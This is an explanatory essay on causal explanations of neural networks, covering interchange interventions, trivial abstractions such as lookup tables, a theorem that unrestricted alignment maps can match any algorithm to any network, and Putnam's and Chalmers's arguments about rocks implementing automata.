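# Trivial causal explanations of black-box models, and compression as a measure of explanation quality

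## What a causal explanation of a model is

A causal explanation of a trained model accounts for the model's behaviour by naming parts that affect one another and stating what would happen if someone changed one of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, look for causal explanations that a person can follow. Some explanations are trivial, meaning that they fit a model perfectly only because an explanation of the same sort fits every model. They therefore give no information about that model in particular. One proposal for telling trivial explanations from informative ones is to measure their length, on the view that a good explanation compresses what it explains.

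Causal facts about a neural network are plentiful. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights and activation functions already account for every aspect of what a network does. According to a Stanford AI Lab post, going through the network's arithmetic does not answer people's questions about a model, such as whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the arithmetic, and the hard part is deciding which omissions are legitimate.

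### A function and the network that computes it

The word "model" can mean a function or the network that computes it. In the black-box view, a model is a function, which only maps inputs to outputs. The network also has internal states, the numbers in its hidden units, which a researcher can record and overwrite. Two networks can compute the same function in quite different ways internally.

A small function illustrates the difference. It takes four binary inputs, giving sixteen possible cases, and returns 1 when "a1 = a2" and "a3 = a4" are both true or both false, and 0 otherwise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it as a simplified version of a task from comparative psychology, in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at the task,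 but pigeons have not.

| a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
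| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the black-box view, this table is all there is to know about any device that computes the function. The table doesn't specify how the device computes it. The output is 1 in exactly the rows with an even number of ones, so a device could count the ones. It could also compare a1 with a2 and a3 with a4, then compare the two results. Pairing a1 with a3 and a2 with a4 instead would give the same sixteen outputs.

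### Causal models and interventions

A causal model commits itself to a method. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. For the pairwise method the variables are the inputs A1 to A4, two intermediate results B1 and B2, and the output C. Three equality gates connect them, each of which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ:

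```
A1 ---+
      +--- (=) B1 ---+
A2 ---+              |
                     +--- (=) C
A3 ---+              |
      +--- (=) B2 ---+
A4 ---+
```

In light notation, B1 = eq(A1, A2), B2 = eq(A3, A4) and C = eq(B1, B2).

An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value and lets the rest of the system run. Fixing B2 at 1, for instance, replaces its gate with a constant. A3 and A4 then have no effect, and the output equals B1.

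In an interchange intervention the chosen value comes from a second input. One input, the base, goes through the system as usual, except that one internal variable takes the value it would have had on another input, the source. Take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, and exchange B1:

1. Run the base. A1 and A2 match, so B1 = 1. A3 and A4 differ, so B2 = 0. The output is C = 0.
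2. Run the source. Here B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, so again C = 0. Record the value of B1, which is 0.
3. Run the base again, but hold B1 at the recorded 0. B2 is still 0, because nothing has touched A3 or A4.
4. The last gate now compares 0 with 0, and C = 1.

Both inputs give 0 on their own, so the result of the intervention depends on which intermediate variables the circuit computes. In the crosswise circuit, these are eq(A1, A3) and eq(A2, A4), which are 0 and 1 respectively on both the base and the source. Exchanging either of them therefore leaves the output at 0. The two circuits agree on every row of the table but give different outputs under intervention.

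### When a simple model abstracts a detailed one

The circuit is a hypothesis about a network, and testing it requires a way to match the two. Geiger and colleagues work this out for a hand-built network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3).

Write p for h1 + h2 and q for h3 + h4. On binary inputs p is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not, and q does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q, and the output unit combines them into

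y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

This comes to 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and to 0 in every other case.

The translation maps the network to the circuit piece by piece. Each network input is a circuit input. B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal, B2 is 1 if h3 and h4 are equal, and C is 1 if y is not above zero. The translation omits the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the circuit.

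We can perform the interchange intervention in the network and then translate the result to the circuit, or translate the intervention first and perform it in the circuit. In the network, the base input gives h1 = 0, h2 = 0, h3 = 0 and h4 = 1. We replace h1 and h2 with their values on the source input, 0 and 1. Then p and q are both 1 and y is 0, which translates to C = 1. In the circuit, the same intervention sets B1 to 0, because the new values of h1 and h2 differ, and holding B1 at 0 also gives C = 1.

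Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when they meet for every intervention under consideration. Let L be the low-level (detailed) model, H the high-level (simple) one, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions. For each low-level intervention i that ω translates,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Whether the circuit matches the network depends on which interventions count. Suppose we set h1 and h2 both to 5, a state that no binary input produces, and leave the second pair matching. The translation gives B1 = 1 because the two units are equal, so the circuit outputs 1. But in the network p is now 10, y is 0.1, and the translated output is 0. Geiger and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to values that internal variables take for some input.

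Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, introduced the notion of abstraction that most of this work builds on. They took the two-route condition from Rubenstein and colleagues, who let the modeller choose τ and ω separately, and showed that this freedom is too great. In one of their examples, X2 copies X1 in the first model, and the two variables are unrelated in the second. The first model allows interventions only on X1, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. When these interventions are paired, each model satisfies the condition with respect to the other, although only the first contains a causal link.

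Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to derive ω from τ. An intervention on the low-level model fixes some variables and leaves a certain set of states possible. τ translates each of these into a high-level state. If the resulting set is exactly the set of states that some high-level intervention leaves possible, that intervention is the counterpart of the low-level one; otherwise there is none. Their voting example replaces 99 individual votes with the totals of three groups. Fixing one person's vote has no counterpart, because the group's total can still vary, but fixing all 33 votes in a group has one, because it fixes the total.

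The high-level model is then an abstraction if τ reaches every high-level state, if the outside factors that drive the two models correspond in the same way, and if the permitted high-level interventions are just the counterparts of the permitted low-level ones. A strong abstraction permits every intervention on the high-level model. A constructive abstraction also gives each high-level variable its own separate group of low-level variables, as the translation above does with h1 and h2 for B1. (Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every low-level state. Geiger and colleagues tolerate gaps, and the small network needs them.)

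### Alignment maps, accuracy and faithfulness

The units in trained networks rarely fall into tidy groups. Geiger and colleagues describe an attempt to match the three-gate circuit to a network that had learned the paired-objects task. No grouping of hidden units matched the circuit, but a match appeared after a rotation of the space that the units span.

A rotation can make this difference because a network may spread one quantity over several units. Suppose two units hold x1 and x2 turned through 20 degrees, as in an example from Geiger and colleagues. Neither unit holds x1, yet nothing has gone missing: turn the coordinates back and each holds one input again. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call the general device an alignment map. It is an invertible function φ that recodes the activations of a layer into equally many new coordinates,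 some of which the researcher assigns to a variable such as B1. An interchange intervention then recodes the base and source states, copies the B1 coordinates across, and undoes the recoding:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the B1 coordinates taken from φ(h_source)).

The network then continues its computation from h_new as usual. A rotation is a simple choice of φ, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows complex, nonlinear choices.

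In practice, researchers fit the map by training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Llama language model, describes the usual method, distributed alignment search, which keeps the network frozen and trains a matrix that picks out a few directions in an activation vector, so that exchanging those directions produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. The standard score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the predicted output. This is ordinary accuracy if base and source are always the same input. Otherwise it is a stricter test, and the Stanford AI Lab post reports that networks can be perfect on the task and still score less than perfectly on this test. But the training aims at the same agreement that the score measures, so the map, as well as the network, may contribute to a high score.

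An explanation is a causal model together with a map that ties its variables to the network. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network does, including under interventions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats faithfulness as a property of the algorithm, the network and the map together. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Geiger and colleagues let the measure depend on which interventions are expected, how the resulting states are compared, and which statistic summarizes the comparisons, because a safety case may require a perfect match on some inputs while a rough match is enough elsewhere. Whether any such measure captures all of faithfulness is disputed. Sutter and colleagues argue that agreement under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

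### Description length, and three questions

The definitions allow some trivial explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which defines an interpretation as an abstraction of a circuit, notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Such an interpretation omits nothing. At the other extreme, an explanation can connect the inputs directly to the output and omit all of the internal workings. Both explanations give exactly the right outputs.

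Description length seems to offer a way to rank the explanations between these two extremes. An object's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. The four-input function takes 16 bits as a list of outputs in a fixed order. It may take more or fewer as a circuit, depending on how many bits the code uses for each gate and wire.

Three questions follow:

1. Does a trivial explanation always exist, whatever the network and whatever the algorithm? Proof can settle this, given assumptions about the network and the maps.
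2. If one does exist, what does it mean to claim that a model "has" an interpretation? The claim might be empty, or it might regain its content once there are limits on the map.
3. Can compression measure the quality of an explanation, for instance by counting its bits together with the bits needed to correct its errors? A short description is not obviously a true account of a mechanism, nor one that people find easier to use.

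## The explanations that every input-output function has

Anyone who knows a network's outputs can write down some causal explanations of it without looking inside. The simplest has two variables, X for the whole input and Y for the output, with an arrow from X to Y. The mechanism for Y is the function f that the network computes. Geiger and colleagues call behaviour "trivial to characterize" in causal terms because any function from inputs to outputs can serve as this mechanism.

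### Input causes output

The hand-built network for the paired-objects task shows why this model counts as a causal abstraction. Group the inputs x1 to x4 together as X, which then has sixteen possible values. Let the output unit stand for Y, with Y = 1 when y is not above zero, and leave the hidden units without a counterpart. The two-variable model allows three kinds of intervention:

1. Fix X, say at (1, 1, 0, 1). The network runs and y comes to 0.01, which translates to Y = 0. The model applies f to the same input and also gets 0.
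2. Fix Y at 1. In the network this means overwriting the output unit with 0, and Y is then 1 on both sides whatever the input.
3. Fix both. Neither side has anything left to compute.

The two sides agree every time, and the check assumes only that the network's input determines its output. The model therefore passes the check for every deterministic network.

The two-variable model passes partly because some interventions are never tested. Geiger and colleagues permit low-level interventions only on groups of units that correspond to a high-level variable, and the hidden units here don't correspond to any. Suppose we permit interventions on hidden units anyway and use Beckers and Halpern's rule to find their high-level counterparts. Overwriting h4 alone leaves every combination of X and Y possible, so its counterpart in the two-variable model is to do nothing. But if we set h4 to 0 while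 the input is (1, 1, 0, 1), then p, q and y are all 0 and the network's answer flips to 1, while the two-variable model still gives 0. Interchange interventions cannot detect this mismatch, because the two-variable model has no intermediate variable to exchange.

Writing f as a lookup table doesn't change the causal model, because the definition treats a mechanism as a function, and a formula and a table that agree on every input are the same function. For example, "Output 1 if the number of ones is even" and the sixteen-row table give the same model. With larger inputs, though, the table becomes much longer than the formula. A table for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels needs 2^784 rows, or about 10^236.

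The table is still an explanation of a sort. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, explaining an outcome means answering questions about what would have been different if something else had changed. The table contains the right answer to every such question about the inputs. It contains no reason why each input produces its output, and no answers to questions about the hidden units.

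### The network as its own explanation

At the other extreme, the network can serve as its own explanation. The maps τ and ω are then identity maps, so the condition for abstraction becomes Run(N with i) = Run(N with i). This explanation does cover the hidden units and gives the right result when h4 is overwritten, but it is no simpler than the network.

The network also has any number of exact redescriptions. If we recode the states of a causal model one-to-one, the result is another causal model that matches the original under suitably translated interventions. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a second machine for the four-input function f:

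D1 = eq(A1, A2), D2 = f(A1, A2, A3, A4), C = D2.

D2 computes the whole answer at once, C copies it, and D1 has no effect on anything. If we recode D1 as B1 and replace D2 with B2 = eq(D1, D2), then on every input B2 equals eq(A3, A4) and C equals eq(B1, B2). The recoded machine is exactly the pairwise circuit with its three equality gates.

However, fixing B2 at 0 in the circuit corresponds to giving D2 a new mechanism in the machine, "the opposite of D1", rather than fixing D2 at a constant. Geiger and colleagues accept such operations if they behave like ordinary interventions, for instance if the order of interventions on two different variables makes no difference. Someone who accepts only constants will say that the machine does not compute eq(A3, A4) anywhere. I doubt that the mathematics alone can settle who is right. The disagreement matters because Sutter and colleagues prove that,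 under some assumptions, a free enough alignment map can match any algorithm to any network.

### A padded explanation

It is easy to add variables to a two-variable model that looks too bare to be a mechanism. We can place a variable Z between X and Y, with Z copying X and Y = f(Z), and still answer every question about the inputs correctly.

The padded model is an abstraction only if Z corresponds to low-level variables of its own, because the definition requires a separate, non-empty group for each high-level variable. On the black-box view, the only low-level variables are the inputs and outputs, which already correspond to X and Y. So the padded model fits all the behaviour but is not an abstraction of the black box. Dropping Z gives back the two-variable model, which is an abstraction of both the network and the padded model.

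We can match Z to any layer inside the network that has a different state for each input, because the map can recover the input from that state. If we overwrite the layer with its state on a source input, the network outputs f(source), and so does the padded model when Z holds the source. The first hidden layer of the hand-built network doesn't qualify, because the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same effect on it, so the sixteen inputs produce only nine states. But we can instead set Z = f(X), make Y a copy of Z, and match Z to the last hidden layer. This works in every network whose output depends only on its last hidden layer. The extra variable adds only the fact that the answer passes through that layer, which was clear from the architecture.

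### Bubble sort without the sorting

Legitimate simplification can also end in a trivial explanation. Geiger and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, which orders a list by going through it repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping them when the left one is larger. From (3, 2, 1), the first pass gives (2, 1, 3) and the second gives (1, 2, 3). A third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The causal model has variables for the list entries at each pass, the value being carried along, and the result of each comparison.

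Geiger and colleagues simplify it in stages. They first remove the comparisons and the carried values, which leaves a series of lists, each computed from the one before. They then merge each position's entries from all later passes into one variable that holds the position's whole history. In the example, the first position's history is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Finally, they replace each history with the value it settles on. The remaining mechanisms only map unsorted lists to sorted ones.

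Each stage may be useful to someone, and a user who just wants a sorted list needs only the last. But merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then combines them, reduces to the same final model, so although that model is true of bubble sort, it gives no information about which algorithm sorted the list.

### Why queries cannot test an intermediate variable

Suppose somebody claims that a network computes eq(A1, A2) on the way to its output. With black-box access, we can only choose an input x and compare the network's output with the output the claim implies, which is f(x). The crosswise circuit, the padded model and the lookup table also imply f(x), so even querying all sixteen possible inputs can't distinguish these explanations. In probabilistic terms, each query has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them, so it doesn't change their relative odds.

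Querying a model can rule out an explanation that implies a wrong output, but when two explanations with different intermediate variables give the same function, queries provide no evidence for one over the other. Only an interchange intervention distinguished the pairwise circuit from the crosswise one.

LIME, a popular explanation method, has this limit by design. It fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to a network's outputs near one input, and its fidelity score depends on how closely the simple model's outputs match the network's. The tree has branches and intermediate steps, but as Geiger and colleagues point out, nothing connects them to the network's internal workings. Two networks that behave the same way therefore get the same explanation, even if their internals differ. Advocates count this as a benefit, since it lets them apply LIME to any model.

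### What "an interpretation exists" can mean

If any causal abstraction counts as an interpretation, then every network has one, because both the two-variable model and the network itself qualify. Saying that a network has an interpretation is then true but uninformative, since a two-variable model perfectly fits each of the 65,536 functions of four binary inputs.

People may instead mean that a short causal abstraction exists, which none of the constructions above guarantees. The two-variable model has a short diagram, but its mechanism has to contain the whole function. Using the network as its own explanation gives an explanation as long as the network. Counting arguments show that most functions have no short description.

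A third claim is that there is an abstraction a person can follow. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, take two criteria for this from earlier work by Lipton. A model is simulatable if a person can hold it in mind all at once, and decomposable if each of its variables has an intuitive meaning. Shortness doesn't ensure either, since a terse program can be baffling and a long recipe made of familiar steps can be easy. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, treat understandability as depending on who receives the explanation and as separate from fidelity to the model. They warn that people may find an explanation more understandable because it confirms what they already believed.

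These claims are easy to confuse, especially in a field that, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. The guarantee that some abstraction exists is no reason to expect one that a safety auditor could use, and it does not make finding a short and faithful one less of an achievement.

### Adding variables from outside the model

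Black-box access can still support informative causal explanations if the researcher adds variables from outside the model. For a classifier that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews, Geiger and colleagues describe a causal model that includes the review, the network and the real quality of the food. Removing everything except food quality and the predicted rating again leaves two variables and one arrow. This causal model is not trivial because it could be false, since some classifiers' predictions might depend only on the service and not on the food.

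Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, build on this idea. They describe each image by features that people recognize, such as a bird's wing shape, and ask which features affect the classifier's output. A feature may correlate with the output only because something unmeasured affects both, so they use an established algorithm called FCI. It starts with every pair of variables linked, removes links where statistical tests indicate independence, and then infers the direction of the remaining links where it can. It identifies some links as causal, attributes others to a hidden common cause, and leaves some undecided between the two.

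They first tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true causes. They generated 5,000 noisy images containing bars, circles and rectangles, with a response that depended only on vertical bars and circles. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were correlated with the response without causing it. A network trained on these images reached 81% accuracy on 2,000 other images. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features to imitate an analyst's oversight. FCI still marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the network's output, and it correctly attributed the correlation between rectangles and the output to an unmeasured common cause.

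Sani and colleagues had no such answer key for real images. For a bird classifier with about 87% accuracy, repeated runs on resampled data most often picked out wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. For a pneumonia classifier with about 75% accuracy, the stable candidates were three findings from radiology reports: atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), infiltration and effusion. These results are plausible, but Sani and colleagues call their assessment subjective and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. LIME and a related method, SHAP, only highlighted regions of the same images. A highlighted region cannot separate wing shape from wing pattern because both are in the same place.

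The approach needs annotated features and assumptions about how statistical independence reflects causal structure. It also leaves out the model's inner workings, a restriction that Sani and colleagues make explicit in the 2025 version of the paper, where the analyst can only query the model. Their graph can show that wing shape matters to a classifier, but two classifiers that compute the same function will get the same graph on the same data.

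Besides the black box, Bjøru and colleagues use a causal model of the concepts and a map that turns concepts, plus unexplained variation, into an input such as a photograph of a face. Their causal model allows no hidden common causes among the concepts, whereas Sani and colleagues allow them. Bjøru and colleagues use the model and the map to estimate how likely it is that changing a concept would have changed the classifier's output, so a mistake in either would pass into the explanation, even if every query to the classifier returned a correct answer.

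### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, offer a formal test of whether an explanation adds knowledge. It applies to local explanations, which concern a model's output at one input x0. Start with a set F of functions that the model might compute. Learning the output f(x0) leaves

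F_predict = all g in F with g(x0) = f(x0).

Learning the explanation as well leaves

F_explain = all g in F_predict that have the same explanation at x0.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one candidate function. To be informative, it must also leave a set with lower Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. The second condition matters because removing a few functions from a very large set may leave it as flexible as before.

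Many popular methods give uninformative explanations. If all we know is that f is differentiable, its gradient at x0 is uninformative, because functions with that gradient can take almost any values a short distance away. SHAP scores are also uninformative about decision trees in general. Gradients become informative if we assume limits on the function's gradient and curvature, and SHAP scores do if we assume a limit on the tree's depth. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood of x0. Günther and colleagues conjecture more broadly that only simple functions have useful local explanations at every input, and they present their theorems as a first version of that claim.

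The trivial explanation "the input causes the output" is true of every function in F, so under this test it removes none. The complete lookup table is also trivial, but it removes every function except f, so it is as informative as possible about the function. No explanation could pass this test by telling the pairwise circuit from the crosswise one, because the candidates are functions and both circuits compute the same function. If the candidates were networks instead, the network's own weights would narrow the set to a single member, but a person would still be unable to follow them.

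### Jørgensen's puzzle

Looking inside the model doesn't remove the problem if there are too few inputs. In a blog post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, Jørgensen describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2. An internal variable X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. X2 has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

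The proposed explanation is a chain in which Y1 causes Y2 and Y2 causes Y3, each copying the one before. Jørgensen matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but matches Y1 to the wrong input, X2. The chain still passes. For example, on input (0, 0), fixing X3 at 1 in the model gives an output of 1, and so does fixing Y2 at 1 in the chain. The two agree for every intervention on the intermediate variable and for both inputs. On the new input (1, 0), however, the chain uses X2 and predicts 0, while the model outputs 1.

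One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any abstraction that is valid on a finite set of inputs, one can construct another underlying model that behaves identically on that set and differently on one other input. Jørgensen agreed and did not find this surprising, but said the puzzle was that the chain misdescribes the mechanism even on the two inputs where all its predictions are right.

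Another commenter suggested attaching the condition X1 = X2 to the explanation, since researchers may reasonably want explanations that hold only for typical inputs. Jørgensen accepted that the condition would make the predictions correct but denied that it would make the chain a good account of the mechanism. This seems right, because the chain would still name X2 as the cause. Changing X1 alone would expose the error, but the condition rules out that change. Sani and colleagues exclude the same situation by assuming that no feature's value always determines another's.

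## The proof that any algorithm can be matched to any network

One interchange intervention was enough to tell the pairwise circuit from the crosswise one. To exchange B1 in a network, we need access to the hidden units and also an alignment map that locates B1 in them. Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers may use any invertible map, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

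### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns maps that recode each layer separately and give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own. It covers interventions that set a variable to a value it takes on some input, or on some input after another intervention of this kind. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, so we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
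2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never put a layer into the same state.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, the layer has some state from which the rest of the network gives that output, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own unit, in a later layer than the variables it depends on, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
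5. The network solves the task on every input.

Some alignment map then makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

A network can be matched to any algorithm that solves the same task, so a network that adds numbers can't be matched to a sorting algorithm. Researchers look inside networks to find out which of several possible algorithms a network uses. If the maps between network and algorithm are unrestricted, a perfect match is no evidence for one of these algorithms over another.

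### A copying network and a detour

A small network shows how the construction works. It has two binary inputs and two hidden units, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. The output is 1 if h1 is above one half and 0 otherwise. The network therefore copies x1 to the output, and x2 has no effect on the output.

The algorithm reaches the same output by a detour:

V = 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 if they match;
output = 1 if V and x2 differ, and 0 if they match.

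The second step undoes the first, so the output is always x1. The copying network and this algorithm satisfy all five assumptions, although few people would say that the network works this way. V needs only one hidden unit, which leaves one unused.

To build the map, we number the four hidden states that inputs produce and write each state's number in both coordinates of its code:

| input | hidden state | code | V | output |
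|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 0 | 1 |

The first coordinate belongs to V, and the second is the spare. We can read V from the first coordinate alone, since 1 and 4 mean V is 0, while 2 and 3 mean V is 1.

Next, we take (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, and exchange V. The first coordinate of the source's code replaces that of the base's code, which gives (2, 1). No input produces this code, so we can assign it any unused hidden state. The 2 means that V is 1, and the 1 means that x2 is 0 on the base, so the algorithm outputs 1. We therefore choose a hidden state with h1 = 1, such as (1, 21), which makes the network output 1 as well, although it outputs 0 on both the base and the source.

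The same rule takes care of all twelve mixed codes. If s is the source's number and b the base's number, the code stands for

φ⁻¹(s, b) = (the algorithm's output for s and b, 10s + b).

The second entry is there only to ensure that no two codes share a hidden state. We can pair off the remaining points of the plane one-to-one, which makes φ invertible everywhere. The network then matches the algorithm for all sixteen combinations of base and source.

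The network contributed very little to this score, because we computed the algorithm's output ourselves and stored it in h1, and the network only passed it on.

### The general proof

Sutter and colleagues extend this construction to any number of layers and variables by induction. They go through the network from input to output and show that three conditions hold at each layer:

- Each variable in the layer has a coordinate that determines its value.
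- After any permitted interventions up to this point, the rest of the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.
- The spare coordinates still determine the values of all variables from earlier layers.

At the input layer, these conditions follow from the assumption that the network solves the task. A layer that holds none of the algorithm's variables keeps its own coordinates, and the conditions carry over from the previous layer. Only the layers that do hold variables need further argument.

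The proof starts with the states that arise in such a layer when nobody intervenes on the layer itself. There are only countably many, because the inputs and the permitted interventions are countable. The real numbers are uncountable, so we can give every state a different number in each coordinate, and any single coordinate then identifies the whole state. Because the earlier layers lose no information, the state determines the values of all the algorithm's variables up to that point.

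An intervention on the layer combines coordinates from different states into a mixed code, which determines what the algorithm would output. For each mixed code, the proof needs an unused state from which the rest of the network gives that output. Assumption 3 guarantees at least one state that gives this output, and because the network is continuous, every state close enough to it gives the same output. There are uncountably many of these nearby states, so there are enough for the countably many mixed codes.

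The proof also requires that different states created by interventions in earlier layers lead to different states in later ones. Geiger and colleagues therefore say that the layers must be roughly bijective, meaning that each state of a layer corresponds to one state of the next.

### How plausible the assumptions are

Inputs are countable for language models, which take finite strings of tokens, and for models that take digital images. The assumption that every output is reachable is a little less certain, because the last layer of a language model can be too narrow for every token in the vocabulary to get the highest score, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. The requirement that the network have enough room for the algorithm excludes some algorithms from shallow networks. For example, each pass of bubble sort depends on the previous one, so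 a long list needs more passes than a three-layer network has layers.

Real networks can also lose information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, almost surely loses no information at initialisation, when its weights are random. Their proof considers the states of all token positions in a layer together and treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. It does not cover the effects of training, but Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same state in the small trained networks they checked.

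The hand-built network for the paired-objects task does lose information. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both set all four units of its first hidden layer to 0. The crosswise circuit needs eq(A1, A3), which is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. No map can recover this value from the hidden layer, so the crosswise circuit is not an abstraction of this network even with unlimited maps, though the pairwise circuit is. Causal abstraction can therefore distinguish some algorithms without any limit on the maps, but only where a network has lost information that one of the algorithms needs.

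Computers do not store exact real numbers. A 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it cannot take a different value for each of a million inputs. This is a bigger problem for the literal construction than for its conclusion, because we could give each variable several coordinates. Two 16-bit coordinates allow about four billion combinations.

### A map that exists but may be impossible to find

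The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. With n inputs and one variable, we have to choose a hidden state for each of n(n − 1) mixed codes, which is 999,000 choices for a thousand inputs. Making these choices requires knowing all the network's states and the outputs that follow from them. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. A new input produces a state that we did not number when we built the code.

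Experiments have to test whether training finds such maps. Geiger and colleagues report that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the required interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of only one of the algorithms in the experiments. Flexible maps matched others almost perfectly, in some cases to networks that had never been trained.

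### Rocks and walls that run programs

Philosophers ran into a similar difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside forces can affect, implements every finite-state automaton. Such an automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument step by step. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B:

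1. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals, and let s1 to s7 be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in each.
3. Let A stand for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B for "s2, s4 or s6".

The rock now goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. A different grouping would match the rock to a different automaton. If running the right program were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds, and Putnam took this as a reason to reject that view of the mind. In 1992, John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, and that a big enough wall would implement any program.

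Chalmers objects that Putnam's grouping covers only what happened to the rock during those seven minutes, so it matches only a trace, the automaton's sequence of states in a single run. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to go from A to B if the surroundings had been slightly different. And if the automaton has further states that it did not visit in that run, the rock needs corresponding physical states that would lead to the right successors. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers by defending only the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program.

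This part of the dispute matters less for neural networks, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers interchange interventions as well as the states of a single run.

### Why separate parts do not help

Chalmers found that his own objection was too weak. If the rock contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting it has, then it implements every automaton that takes no input. It would also make the correct transitions from the unvisited states.

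Automata with inputs are only slightly harder to match. The object needs a dial, the right outputs for every input, and an input memory, which is a part that enters a different state for every possible history of inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a device that outputs 0 for every input. If it also has a dial and records its inputs, it implements an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. He finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

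His conditions closely resemble two of the theorem's assumptions. A network that loses no information about its input has an input memory in every layer, and one that solves the task has the right outputs.

Chalmers's remedy is to require structure inside the states. In his combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, and each value changes by a rule that may depend on the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate part for each value and these parts affect one another in the corresponding way. He argues that very few physical systems meet this condition for a complex automaton. An input memory that records everything in one place does not meet it, because it has no separate part for each value.

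The theorem covers this stricter notion because a map can create the parts. In the copying network, V has its own coordinate. We can change it without changing the spare coordinate, and the output matches the algorithm's prediction for every combination of values. With more variables, those in later layers also respond correctly to changes in earlier ones. This works because the construction puts a complete record of the layer's state into every coordinate. Giving each part a separate copy of the memory satisfies Chalmers's requirement, which only rules out a single undivided memory.

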